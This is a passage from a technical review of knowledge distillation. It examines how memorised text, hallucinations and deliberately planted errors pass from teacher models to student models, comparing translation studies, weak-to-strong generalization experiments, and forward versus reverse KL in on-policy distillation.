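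Each translation direction had three models. The teacher was a large transformer trained on the human translations for 300,000 steps. The student was a smaller transformer trained on the teacher's translations for 100,000 steps. The baseline was the same size as the student and trained for the same number of steps, but on the human translations.

The baseline, which had no teacher, is a stricter control than most because it trained on every human translation, while the student trained on none of them directly. If only direct exposure mattered, the baseline would reproduce more of the human text. The two models had the same source sentences and differed only in their targets, so if the student consistently reproduces more, the teacher's translations are probably the cause.

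### Measuring memorisation and hallucination

The replication rate is the share of training sentences for which a model's translation matches the recorded one word for word. Many exact matches don't indicate memorisation, since a short sentence may have only one natural translation.

Extractive memorisation, a stricter measure from *Finding Memo* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022), requires the model to produce the exact target after reading at most 75% of the source. In one of their training examples, the German translation of "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" left out the courses. Their model gave the same German sentence when the English ended in "University Courses" or "Summer Courses", so memorising one translation also caused errors in translating similar sentences. Dankers and Raunak report extractive memorisation as a share of the replicated sentences, after removing several kinds of sentence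 for which an early match might be legitimate.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) distinguish detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory ones, which repeat a phrase. One of their models translated a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas as a rambling, repetitive one about the United States.

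Dankers and Raunak count a translation as oscillatory if it repeats a two-word sequence at least ten times and the source has no such repetition. To find detached hallucinations, which they call natural hallucinations, they look for translations that a model produces at least five times and exclude those with high automatic quality scores. This method is only a rough proxy, because a stock phrase can be a poor translation and still be related to the source.

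### Large percentages of small rates

The table shows the published rates averaged over the five directions. The last column averages the relative change in each direction, so it differs slightly from the change calculated from the averaged rates.

| | Teacher | Student | Baseline | Student relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations replicated | 18.4% | 15.7% | 15.2% | +3.4% |
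| Extractively memorised, as a share of those replicated | 2.10% | 1.25% | 0.83% | +57% |
| Natural hallucinations | 1.01% | 0.99% | 0.89% | +13.8% |
| Oscillatory hallucinations | 0.017% | 0.041% | 0.033% | +31% |

All the increases in the last column are relative. The 3.4% rise in replication is only half a percentage point, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the rise was almost the same in every translation direction (0.47 to 0.51 points). Natural hallucinations rose by about a tenth of a point and oscillatory ones by about a hundredth. The 57% rise in extractive memorisation corresponds to roughly 97,000 memorised sentences for the students and 61,000 for the baselines, out of 134 million training pairs.

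Students also reproduced 35.3% of their teachers' own translations word for word. Dankers and Raunak don't report how often the baseline produced the same translations, so this figure doesn't measure how much the students copied.

### How the human text reached the student

On average, 18.4% of the teacher's translations were identical to the human ones it had trained on, and these went into the student's training data. The student saw only about a fifth of the human translations, but it reproduced slightly more human text than the baseline, which had trained on all of them.

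The student reproduced 35.3% of its own training targets, while the baseline reproduced 15.2% of its own. A teacher's translations are more regular than those of many different people, and de Gibert and colleagues suggest that this predictability makes them easier for students to memorise.

Extractive memorisation is better evidence than replication that particular strings passed from teacher to student, because a competent translator usually could not supply words for a part of the source it had not seen. Some cases may still be guesses. In one of Dankers and Raunak's examples, the student is given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team", without the words for football, and produces "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", which would be a sensible guess for any model. But the student had far more of these cases than the baseline, which could also guess.

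Students also memorised the teacher's own wording. Of the sentences they extractively memorised, 41% matched the human translation and 59% matched only the teacher's. One student, given only the fragment "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the name of a website, AmarillasLatinas.net, that came later in the full source. The teacher did not add it when given the same fragment. The student had therefore memorised a sentence that the teacher had translated without memorising, so it did not inherit this fault.

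### Which memories pass on

Dankers and Raunak also compared subsets of the training data, and the results suggest that the teacher's most unusual memories mostly stay behind.

For each sentence pair, the researchers estimated how much training on that pair raised the model's probability of producing the human translation. A high score means that a model would be unlikely to produce the translation without having seen it. The teacher replicated many of the high-scoring translations, but the student and baseline replicated fewer of them than of ordinary ones, probably because smaller models have less capacity for exceptions.

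The student also copied very little from the 10,000 translations the teacher was least confident about. Many of these were hallucinations or came from mismatched sentence pairs.

Where the human translations were poor, the student often scored higher than both the teacher and the baseline on an automatic quality metric. One French sentence about a cheese called Pikauba was paired with a German "translation" about the world's most expensive cheese, made from donkey's milk. The teacher reproduced little of this, and its translation was closer to the source. The student's translation scored 0.62, against 0.47 for both the teacher and the baseline. Dankers and Raunak call this amplified denoising. The teacher fails to fit some of the noise in the human data, and the student then fails to fit some of the noise in the teacher's translations.

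*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) counted individual inherited memories, which the translation study did not. The researchers trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters, and a student and a baseline with 1.4 billion each, on a million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

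The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student had memorised only 18 of them. Both other models had also memorised nearly all of the student's 706 memorised passages, which would have looked inherited from the teacher if there had been no baseline.

That student learned from the teacher's probabilities, but Borkar and colleagues also trained one on text the teacher had written, as in the translation study. It memorised the same share of passages overall, but 50 of them were passages the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Training on the teacher's text therefore passed on more of these teacher-specific passages, though still few.

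These students memorised less than their baseline, while the translation students memorised more. For students trained on the teacher's text, the task may explain much of the difference. A passage of web text can continue in so many ways that the teacher rarely reproduces the original. A sentence has far fewer good translations, so the translation student's training data included many more of the original targets.

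### More loops than the teacher

A student can repeat its teacher's specific mistakes, or it can become more prone to a type of mistake, even on sentences the teacher translated well. Someone who knows the teacher's errors can predict where a student will repeat them, but not where it will make new ones.

Most of the student's oscillatory hallucinations were not copied from the teacher. The teacher looped on about 174 sentences per million, the baseline on 326 and the student on 414. Even if the student had repeated all the teacher's loops, they would account for only 42% of its own.

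The clearest case is French to German, where the teacher looped on 180 sentences per million, the baseline on 450 and the student on 730. At least 550 of the student's loops were on sentences where the teacher had not looped, which is more than the baseline's total. However, the Polish-to-English student looped slightly less than its baseline.

A single shared error can be misleading evidence of inheritance. The teacher translated one long sentence about a Canadian horse race as the word "Stakes", repeated over and over. The baseline did the same, although it had never seen the teacher's output. The student had trained on that output but produced a clumsy translation without the repetition.

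Small reasoning models can also get stuck repeating text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to a student with 1.5 billion parameters and its 32-billion-parameter teacher. When each model always chose its most probable next token, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. In one case, they let the teacher continue from just before the student got stuck, and the teacher made progress.

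Pipis and colleagues suggest that a student may loop because it can't tell which step is the right one. Suppose the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and repeats an earlier one 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, it gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Repeating the earlier step, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so a student that always picks the most probable step will repeat it every time.

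This explains why a weak student might loop more than a strong teacher, but not why it would loop more than a baseline of the same size. Pipis and colleagues did not include a control model trained without a teacher. One possible reason, which de Gibert and colleagues discuss, is that predictable training text makes a student rely more on common word sequences and less on the source. The translation study did not test this.

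Natural hallucinations look more like inherited errors, since the student's rate was close to the teacher's and well above the baseline's. A teacher's translations can contain more hallucinations than the human translations do. In 2021, Raunak and colleagues had a teacher retranslate a training set of 160,000 sentences, and the number of suspected hallucinations rose from 41 to 120. But the similar rates of the student and teacher don't show that they hallucinated on the same sentences, and Dankers and Raunak did not report the overlap.

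A student can hallucinate less than its teacher while still repeating some of the teacher's hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) compared a small distilled model, SMaLL100, with its much larger teacher. For translation between English and languages with little training data, the student hallucinated on 2.4% of sentences and the teacher on 11.2%. Some of the student's toxic hallucinations were exact copies of the teacher's. The student may have inherited them, but the researchers also found the same toxic text in the web data behind the training set, so both models could have learned it there.

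### Changing what the teacher writes

Dankers and Raunak's remedy, Adaptive-SeqKD, trains the teacher a little more before it translates the student's training data. They selected 500,000 sentences that the teacher translated confidently and close to the human version, then trained it on them for 200 steps. This selection favours clean translations over noisy ones, so the extra training can reduce memorisation even though the teacher can already reproduce the text.

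| Relative change in the student | After selected sentences | After random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive memorisation | −23.7% | −11.9% |
| Oscillatory hallucinations | −58.9% | +9.8% |
| Translation quality (BLEU) | −0.2% | −1.2% |

The remedy worked much better on loops than on memorised text. A 59% fall would take the average student from 414 loops per million to about 170, well below the baseline's 326. Extractive memorisation would still be roughly 20% above the baseline, and the effect varied considerably between translation directions.

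The teacher's own loops fell by a similar proportion, 55%, but from a much lower starting point. The teacher produced about 96 fewer loops per million and the student 244 fewer, so many of the loops the student lost could not have been copies of the teacher's. The teacher's text apparently affects how prone a student is to looping in general.

In the main experiments, the teacher chose the most probable word at each step. Kim and Rush had recommended beam search, which takes more computation because it tracks several partial translations at once. When Dankers and Raunak switched to beam search, the students produced fewer loops, in some cases fewer than the baseline, but their rate of natural hallucinations remained well above the baseline's. The rise in loops may therefore be partly due to choosing the most probable word at each step.

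In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave students ten of the teacher's translations for each sentence. In most of the seven translation directions tested, these students hallucinated less than students given a single translation. The exception was English to Bambara, where the teacher was especially weak and ten translations from beam search led to more hallucinations than one.

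## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

The translation students were smaller than their teachers, as students usually are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did the opposite and fine-tuned strong language models on labels from much weaker ones. A strong student could probably have avoided many of its teacher's mistakes, so lack of ability is less likely to explain the ones it repeats.

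People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a weak model teaching a strong one as a version of this problem that they could study now.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were solving chess puzzles, predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, and answering two-option questions converted from 22 language datasets.

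For each task, they trained a weak model on the reference labels for one part of the data and used it to label another part. They then fine-tuned a strong student on the weak model's labels. They also fine-tuned the same strong model on reference labels, which gives an untaught control. Their score is the share of the gap between teacher and control that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (control's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

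If the teacher is right on 60% of items, the control on 90% and the student on 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the control. A student that reproduced its teacher's answers would recover none of it.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the chatbot replies they usually recovered only about a tenth, and in chess they recovered almost none with the weakest teachers. A student that recovers any of the gap has not copied its teacher completely, but it can recover much of the gap and still repeat many of its teacher's errors.

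### Agreement on two-option questions

Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test items. Agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy. They took this as a sign that students were imitating some of the teacher's errors.

With only two options, agreement and the two accuracies are enough to work out how many errors the models share. Let a be the teacher's accuracy (here it is not the loss weight of earlier sections), s the student's accuracy and g their agreement. The sum a + s + g counts every item once, and counts the items that both models get right two more times. It follows that

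both right = (a + s + g − 1) / 2

both wrong = g − both right = (1 + g − a − s) / 2

The repeat rate is the second quantity divided by 1 − a. Suppose a is 0.70, s is 0.75 and g is 0.85. The counts out of 100 items are as follows.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Teacher wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The student repeats 20 of the teacher's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If its errors were independent of the teacher's, it would repeat a quarter of them. The student is still more accurate than its teacher because it corrects ten of the teacher's errors and adds only five of its own. The jet student LorentzNet is also more accurate than its teacher when taught by ParT.

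The table also helps to interpret the finding by Burns and colleagues that a student can agree with its teacher more often than the teacher is right. This happens exactly when the errors the two models share outnumber the errors that only the student makes. So in the cases they describe, most of the student's mistakes were also its teacher's. Independent errors could not produce this if the teacher is right more than half the time.

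If two models find the same items hard, their agreement could exceed the teacher's accuracy without any inheritance of errors. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of items, and a control that never saw the teacher's labels is right on 90% and agrees with the teacher on 76%. The formula then gives 8 errors per 100 items that the control shares with the teacher and 2 that it makes alone. Burns and colleagues trained suitable controls but reported agreement only for the students.

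### Student size and length of training

Larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller students did, especially on items the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models have more capacity to imitate. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

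When there are only two options, a falling repeat rate means rising accuracy on the items the teacher gets wrong. Larger models would probably be more accurate on those items whatever labels they had trained on, so without the control's repeat rate at each size, the trend does not show that larger students copy less.

Changes during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its test accuracy on the chatbot replies often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The fall can't have come from memorising repeated examples, so the student was probably learning a general pattern in the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at peak test accuracy, which requires reference labels to identify, would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task and about 15 on the language tasks.

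### Rewarding the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce imitation with an added confidence loss, which gives some weight to the student's own current verdict:

L = (1 − w) · CE(q, p) + w · CE(v, p)

As before, q and p are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The new term v is the student's own predicted label, treated as certain. The weight w rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. Using this formula is equivalent to training the student on the mixed target (1 − w)q + w·v.

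Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.30, but the student favours it. At w = 0.5, the target for the right answer is 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65, so training no longer pushes the student into the teacher's mistake. If the student favours the wrong answer instead, the target for the right one is 0.15, below the teacher's 0.30. The added term strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, so it should help most when the student is much better than its teacher.

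The results fit this. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, while smaller students did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Agreement fell, mainly because students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formula above, those students repeated fewer than half of their teacher's errors.

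Later methods also rely on the strong model's own signals. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then designed methods that recovered up to 97%. One that reached 93% compares each weak label with a signal from the strong model's internal activations and rarely trains on examples where the two disagree. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

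### Errors that are easy to predict

How much a student copies also depends on what kind of mistakes its teacher makes. Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions. The teachers used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student was barely more accurate than its teacher, and the two agreed far more often than the teacher was right. The researchers then replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of randomly flipped labels. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the student was much more accurate than its labels.

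They also tested an extreme case with the language models by adding a sentence with the teacher's verdict to every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. Strong students evidently copy a weak teacher almost completely when copying is easy enough.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of this for students that are linear in the features they use. The teacher's error splits into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot, which it filters out. For the simplest kind of student, the squared errors are

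teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + the error it would make even with correct labels

The student therefore outperforms its teacher when the filtered part of the teacher's error is larger than the error the student would make if trained on correct labels. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error.

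This account assumes unlimited teacher-labelled data. If so, a larger student that can represent everything a smaller one can would inherit at least as much error. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer errors. Limited fine-tuning data is a likely reason for the difference, and Burns and colleagues expected a student with unlimited data to imitate its teacher perfectly.

Real annotation mistakes also seem to vary in how readily students learn them. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a small language model that learned to find names and other entities in text from a large model's annotations. About 80% of the entities the small model missed or only partly marked were ones the large model had also gotten wrong, compared with 55% of the entities it gave the wrong type. Mistakes about where a name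 begins and ends may follow a more regular pattern, which would make them easier to learn. However, there was no comparison with a model that hadn't been trained on the large model's annotations, and these percentages also depend on how often the large model makes each kind of mistake.

### Complementary knowledge

The gains from weak teachers vary widely between tasks, and Goel and colleagues looked for a way to predict them. They formed 12 pairs from four teachers of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, then trained each student on its paired teacher's labels for 15 of the two-option language tasks. Before training, they used CAPA to measure how similar each teacher and student were. They defined the gain as the student's improvement over its initial accuracy.

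Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this probably reflects the student's initial accuracy, because a student that starts near chance is unlike its teacher and also has a lot to gain. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation was −0.35. That is still statistically significant, but similarity depended mostly on the task, so the 180 runs provide much less evidence than 180 independent runs would. The researchers had also dropped three weaker teachers after some of those teachers' students lost accuracy.

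Goel and colleagues explain the student's gains by complementary knowledge. The student can learn from the teacher's labels when the two models make different mistakes, because the labels are often right where the student would have been wrong. If the models make the same mistakes, the labels mostly repeat errors the student already makes. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so Goel and colleagues expect less benefit from this kind of training in future.

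They tested the explanation using a control, a strong model fine-tuned on reference labels. On test items that the control got wrong and the weak teacher got right, the student was right 42% of the time, compared with about 12% when both were wrong. The teacher had apparently passed on some knowledge that the control lacked. However, part of the 42% may be due to chance, because retraining on a different half of the data changed about 11% of a model's predictions, and items on which the teacher and control disagree are likely to be borderline.

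### Repeat rates with a control

Goel and colleagues did not report repeat rates, but the same experiment allows a rough comparison of them. On average, the teacher was right on 79.2% of test items and the control on 86.3%. At least one was right on 89.2%, so both were wrong on 10.8%. Combining these figures with the taught student's accuracy on each group of items gives the following estimates.

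| Per 1,000 test items | Control | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's 208 errors repeated | 108 (52%) | 123 (59%) |
| Errors where the teacher is right | 29 | 38 |

The student repeats about 7 percentage points more of the teacher's errors than the control does. But it also makes more mistakes on the items the teacher gets right. Its odds of an error are about 1.3 times the control's in both rows, so a general loss of accuracy would explain these figures about as well as copying would.

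The estimates are also imprecise. They imply a student accuracy of 83.9%, but the published figure is 82.5%, because averages over tasks do not combine exactly. If the teacher also made every error in that 1.4-point gap, the repeat rate would be 66%. The control is imperfect because it learned from the same half of the data as the teacher, while the student learned from the other half. Finally, the students were trained with the confidence loss, which reduces copying.

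Among items that the teacher got wrong and the control got right, the student repeated the teacher's wrong answer on 44% of the items it had trained on and 28% of new items. The control had seen neither set. Much of the difference probably arose because the student memorised particular wrong labels.

A student's accuracy can also limit how many of its teacher's errors it could have inherited. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students on a weak teacher's labels for multiple-choice questions and compared them with students trained on the same number of correct labels.

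| Accuracy | Qwen3 student (14 billion parameters) | OLMo2 student (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained on weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Trained on weak labels judged reliable | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

The Qwen3 teacher was wrong on 47.4% of questions and its student on 14.0%, so the student cannot have repeated more than 30% of the teacher's errors. This student was also only one percentage point less accurate than the student trained on correct labels.

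The OLMo2 student did much worse, scoring 6.5 points lower than when trained on correct labels. Selecting the labels most likely to be right recovered nearly all of that loss. This suggests that the teacher's wrong labels caused most of it, although the selection also favoured easier questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared accuracy rather than individual answers, so the wrong labels could have led the student to repeat its teacher's mistakes or to make different ones.

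## Mistakes planted in a teacher at a known rate

In most of the experiments so far, the student might have made its teacher's mistakes anyway. Untaught jet taggers, for example, made about two-thirds of their teachers' false positives. An experimenter can remove most of this doubt by training the teacher to make a mistake that the student almost never makes, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did with "tha". If the student then starts making it, shared difficulty is a poor explanation, because the student almost never made that mistake on the same task before.

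*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) planted mistakes of this kind in teacher language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often the students inherited them.

### A list that ends one item early

Each model received eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and had to return a list scoring all eight. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the teachers on example lists, each with a 20% chance of missing its last item. The teachers then ended the list after the seventh item in 19% to 22% of their outputs. Before distillation, the students did so at most once in 808 outputs.

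The cuts were random, so there was no fixed set of lists that the teacher got wrong. In this experiment, a student can therefore inherit a tendency to err, but not a wrong answer to a particular question. The repeat rate doesn't apply because it compares two models item by item. Li and colleagues instead measured the share of a student's outputs that contained the error, before and after distillation.

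### On-policy distillation and the two directions of KL

The translation students learned from text their teachers had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own outputs and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections in the situations it reaches. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all used this method.

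The developer must also choose a direction for the KL divergence. Forward KL is the KL term in the standard distillation loss. Reverse KL swaps the student's probabilities, p, and the teacher's, q:

reverse KL = sum over k of p(k) · log(p(k)/q(k))

Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, so the loss is high if the student rarely produces something the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each option by the student's probability, so it penalises the student for producing things the teacher rarely produces, but hardly at all for leaving out some of what the teacher produces. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the first mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

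Either way, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, errors included, so a student with enough capacity and unlimited training should learn to do so.

Developers usually pair forward KL with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out that the KL direction and the source of the text are separate choices, and they test all four combinations. Li and colleagues used student-written text for both directions, so their main comparison isolates the effect of the KL direction.

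### Results after 42 training steps

The table shows how much the error rate rose, in percentage points, after 42 steps of 128 prompts each. The last column is for students trained in the ordinary way on text the teacher generated.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
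| Llama 3, 3B from 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B from 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B from 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7B from 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

Students trained with forward KL inherited the error in every run, while those trained with reverse KL inherited almost none of it. Before distillation, the Qwen3 student ended 0.011% of its lists early, measured across 300,600 outputs. A rise to about 13.4% makes early endings roughly 1,200 times as likely, far more than the nine-to-one ratio in the contract example.

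The students' error rates also rose with the teacher's. When Li and colleagues planted the early ending at other rates, training with forward KL raised the student's error rate by 1.5 points (after 84 steps) when the teacher erred on 2% of outputs, 25 points when it erred on 48%, and 63 points when it erred on 78%. If the increase were a side effect of forward-KL training, it would not depend on the teacher's error rate in this way.

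The students in the last column started from an earlier version of the model and trained for 71 steps, so the comparison isn't matched. In a matched test on Qwen3, with the same starting point, prompts and number of steps, training on the teacher's text raised the error rate by 10.1 points. A short training run therefore doesn't by itself explain why reverse KL failed to pass on the error.

At the point where the teacher sometimes ends the list, reverse KL reduced the Qwen3 student's divergence from its teacher by less than 1%, compared with more than 70% for forward KL. Reverse KL did teach the student something over the rest of the text, where it reduced the divergence by about 9%, mostly on the scores.

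### Duplicated IDs and wrong database queries

Ending a list early might be a special case, so Li and colleagues also planted other errors. Two teachers repeated the fourth item's ID in fifth place in about 20% of their lists. Training with forward KL raised the rate of this error by 19.9 points in the Qwen3 student and 14.3 points in the Llama student, while reverse KL did not raise it in either.

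They also tested models that turn questions into SQL database queries. One teacher sometimes added a sentence after the query. Another sometimes wrote "LIMIT 2" instead of "LIMIT 1", so the query ran normally but could return an extra row. Of the planted errors, this one is the most like an ordinary wrong answer. The teacher made it on 12.9% of the relevant outputs. When every training prompt involved that choice, forward-KL students reached 13.5%, while reverse-KL students never made the error. On the standard prompts, where the choice came up less often, forward KL needed about twice as many steps.

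The teacher that added a sentence passed on only part of its error. Forward-KL students kept writing after 25% of their queries, compared with 14% for the teacher, but they never wrote the teacher's sentence. They usually began a second query instead. Similarly, when a teacher sometimes inserted a particular ten-token false ID, forward-KL students learned to write false IDs but not that one. On-policy training explains this, because a student can learn how the teacher continues a false ID only after starting to write one itself.

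This is a problem for measures that count matching wrong answers. The same-wrong-answer rate would show no inheritance in these students, even though they had learned from the teacher where to make mistakes.

### Why reverse KL barely moves a rare choice

The gradient explains most of the difference. For forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for option k is p(k) − q(k), as for the soft-label loss earlier. Raising one raw score raises that option's probability and lowers all the others in proportion. Applying this to the reverse formula gives a slope of

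p(k) · (log(p(k)/q(k)) − reverse KL)

The whole expression is multiplied by p(k), the student's probability of choosing option k, so if the student almost never chooses an option, the slope is close to zero however often the teacher chooses it.

Suppose the teacher ends the list early with probability 0.2. The next table gives the size of the push towards the teacher's choice at several starting points.

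| Student's probability of ending early | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.200 | 0.0008 | about 250 |
| 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.0055 | about 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.032 | about 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.073 | about 1.4 |

The teacher often scores only the tokens the student has written, so the student has to make the error before the teacher can reward it. A student that ends 0.011% of its lists early would be expected to do so about 0.6 times in the 5,376 lists it writes over 42 steps. But sampling isn't the main obstacle, because Li and colleagues also trained students with the full reverse KL, which compares the probabilities of every possible token at each position. On Qwen3, those students made the error in only 2 of 4,000 outputs.

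The decisions after the seventh item accounted for about 0.1% of the total gradient under reverse KL, compared with 5% to 14% under forward KL. To test the explanation, they enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at those decisions to the size of the forward-KL gradient, without changing its direction or anything elsewhere in the text. After 42 steps, the error rate was 20% for Qwen3 and 24% for Llama. Tripling the original gradient at those decisions instead raised the Qwen3 rate to 7%.

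Conversely, shrinking forward KL's gradient at the same decisions to the size of reverse KL's lowered the error rate from 17% to 9% on Qwen3 and from 21% to zero on Llama. On Llama, the size of the gradient at this one decision is therefore enough to explain why forward KL passes on the error and reverse KL does not. On Qwen3, updates elsewhere in the text must also have contributed, since about half the effect remained.

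The formula predicts speed much less reliably. For reverse KL starting from the clean Qwen3 student, it predicted a rise of 1.7 points, but the student showed none. At ten times the learning rate, it predicted a rise of 9.3 points, but the main set of runs showed 0.1. The formula treats each decision as separate, but in a real model the same parameters affect all of them.

### Reverse KL also delays correct answers

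The formula applies equally to errors and knowledge. Armandpour and colleagues note that the factor p(k) limits a teacher's ability to introduce any continuation the student doesn't already produce.

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) tested this in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, using correct answers that a student could not guess. They gave the teacher a document listing 64 names with random codes, and trained a student without the document to recall the codes. In the easiest version, forward-KL students stopped improving within 100 steps, while reverse-KL students were still improving at step 400. With longer or less predictable codes, reverse KL fell further behind. A company that chose reverse KL to keep out its teacher's rare mistakes would also slow the student's learning of anything that the teacher knew and the student did not.

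Piskorz and colleagues found a similar pattern for a habit that is neither right nor wrong. They told a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into students that normally reasoned in English. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on their own text. Reverse KL on the teacher's text did pass on the habit, so using reverse KL is not enough by itself to prevent inheritance.

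### How the error can still get through

Reverse KL delays a rare error but doesn't always block it. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the early ending at close to the teacher's rate, while the other five almost never showed it. With the full reverse KL, all five runs acquired it. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs reached about the teacher's rate. Li and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families.

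A student that already makes the error occasionally is much more vulnerable. The researchers fine-tuned students to end lists early at various low rates, then trained them with reverse KL for the usual 42 steps.

| Student | Error rate before distillation | Rise after reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.011% | under 0.05 points |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.051% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.11% | 11.7 points |
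| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.087% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.33% | 14.7 points |

Somewhere between one teacher error in 2,000 outputs and one in 900, the Qwen3 student went abruptly from almost no inheritance to more than half the teacher's error rate. It would be hard to tell these students apart with an ordinary test, because a model that errs on 0.1% of outputs has a 45% chance of making no errors in 800 outputs.

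A rare error can also spread through a more common one. Li and colleagues trained a student that often ran past the end of the list and never stopped early. The teacher with the planted error corrected the overruns under reverse KL, but in doing so it also passed on the early ending, which rose by 9 points. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overruns just as well and passed on no early endings. The first teacher had apparently taught a general tendency to stop sooner. (Correct answers can carry unintended behaviour in a related way.)

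Some developers use a variant of reverse KL that pushes the student beyond its teacher. With one exception, this variant didn't introduce the rare error within 42 steps, but it amplified errors that were already spreading. In a Qwen3 student that initially made the error in 1.3% of outputs, ordinary reverse KL raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The stronger variant raised it by 48 points, to more than twice the teacher's rate.

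### Errors that greedy testing misses

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. This makes the results repeatable but can hide an inherited error. A student that ends a list early with probability 0.2 and continues with probability 0.8 will always continue under greedy decoding. If users receive sampled outputs, about one in five will be missing an item.

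Greedy decoding mostly hid the planted error in the Qwen3 results. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of greedy outputs were valid, although 13.4% of sampled outputs contained the planted error. One student that already made the error before reverse-KL training ended with an error rate of about 20%, yet all its greedy outputs were valid. The teachers' greedy outputs were also valid, so testing them with greedy decoding would not have revealed the error either.

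Greedy testing did reveal some damage in other model families. Valid outputs fell to between 91.5% and 94.3% for Llama and between 89.2% and 91.0% for Olmo 3. The highest possible figure was 95.3% because some of the test lists were faulty. These drops were still much smaller than the sampled error rate of about 20%.

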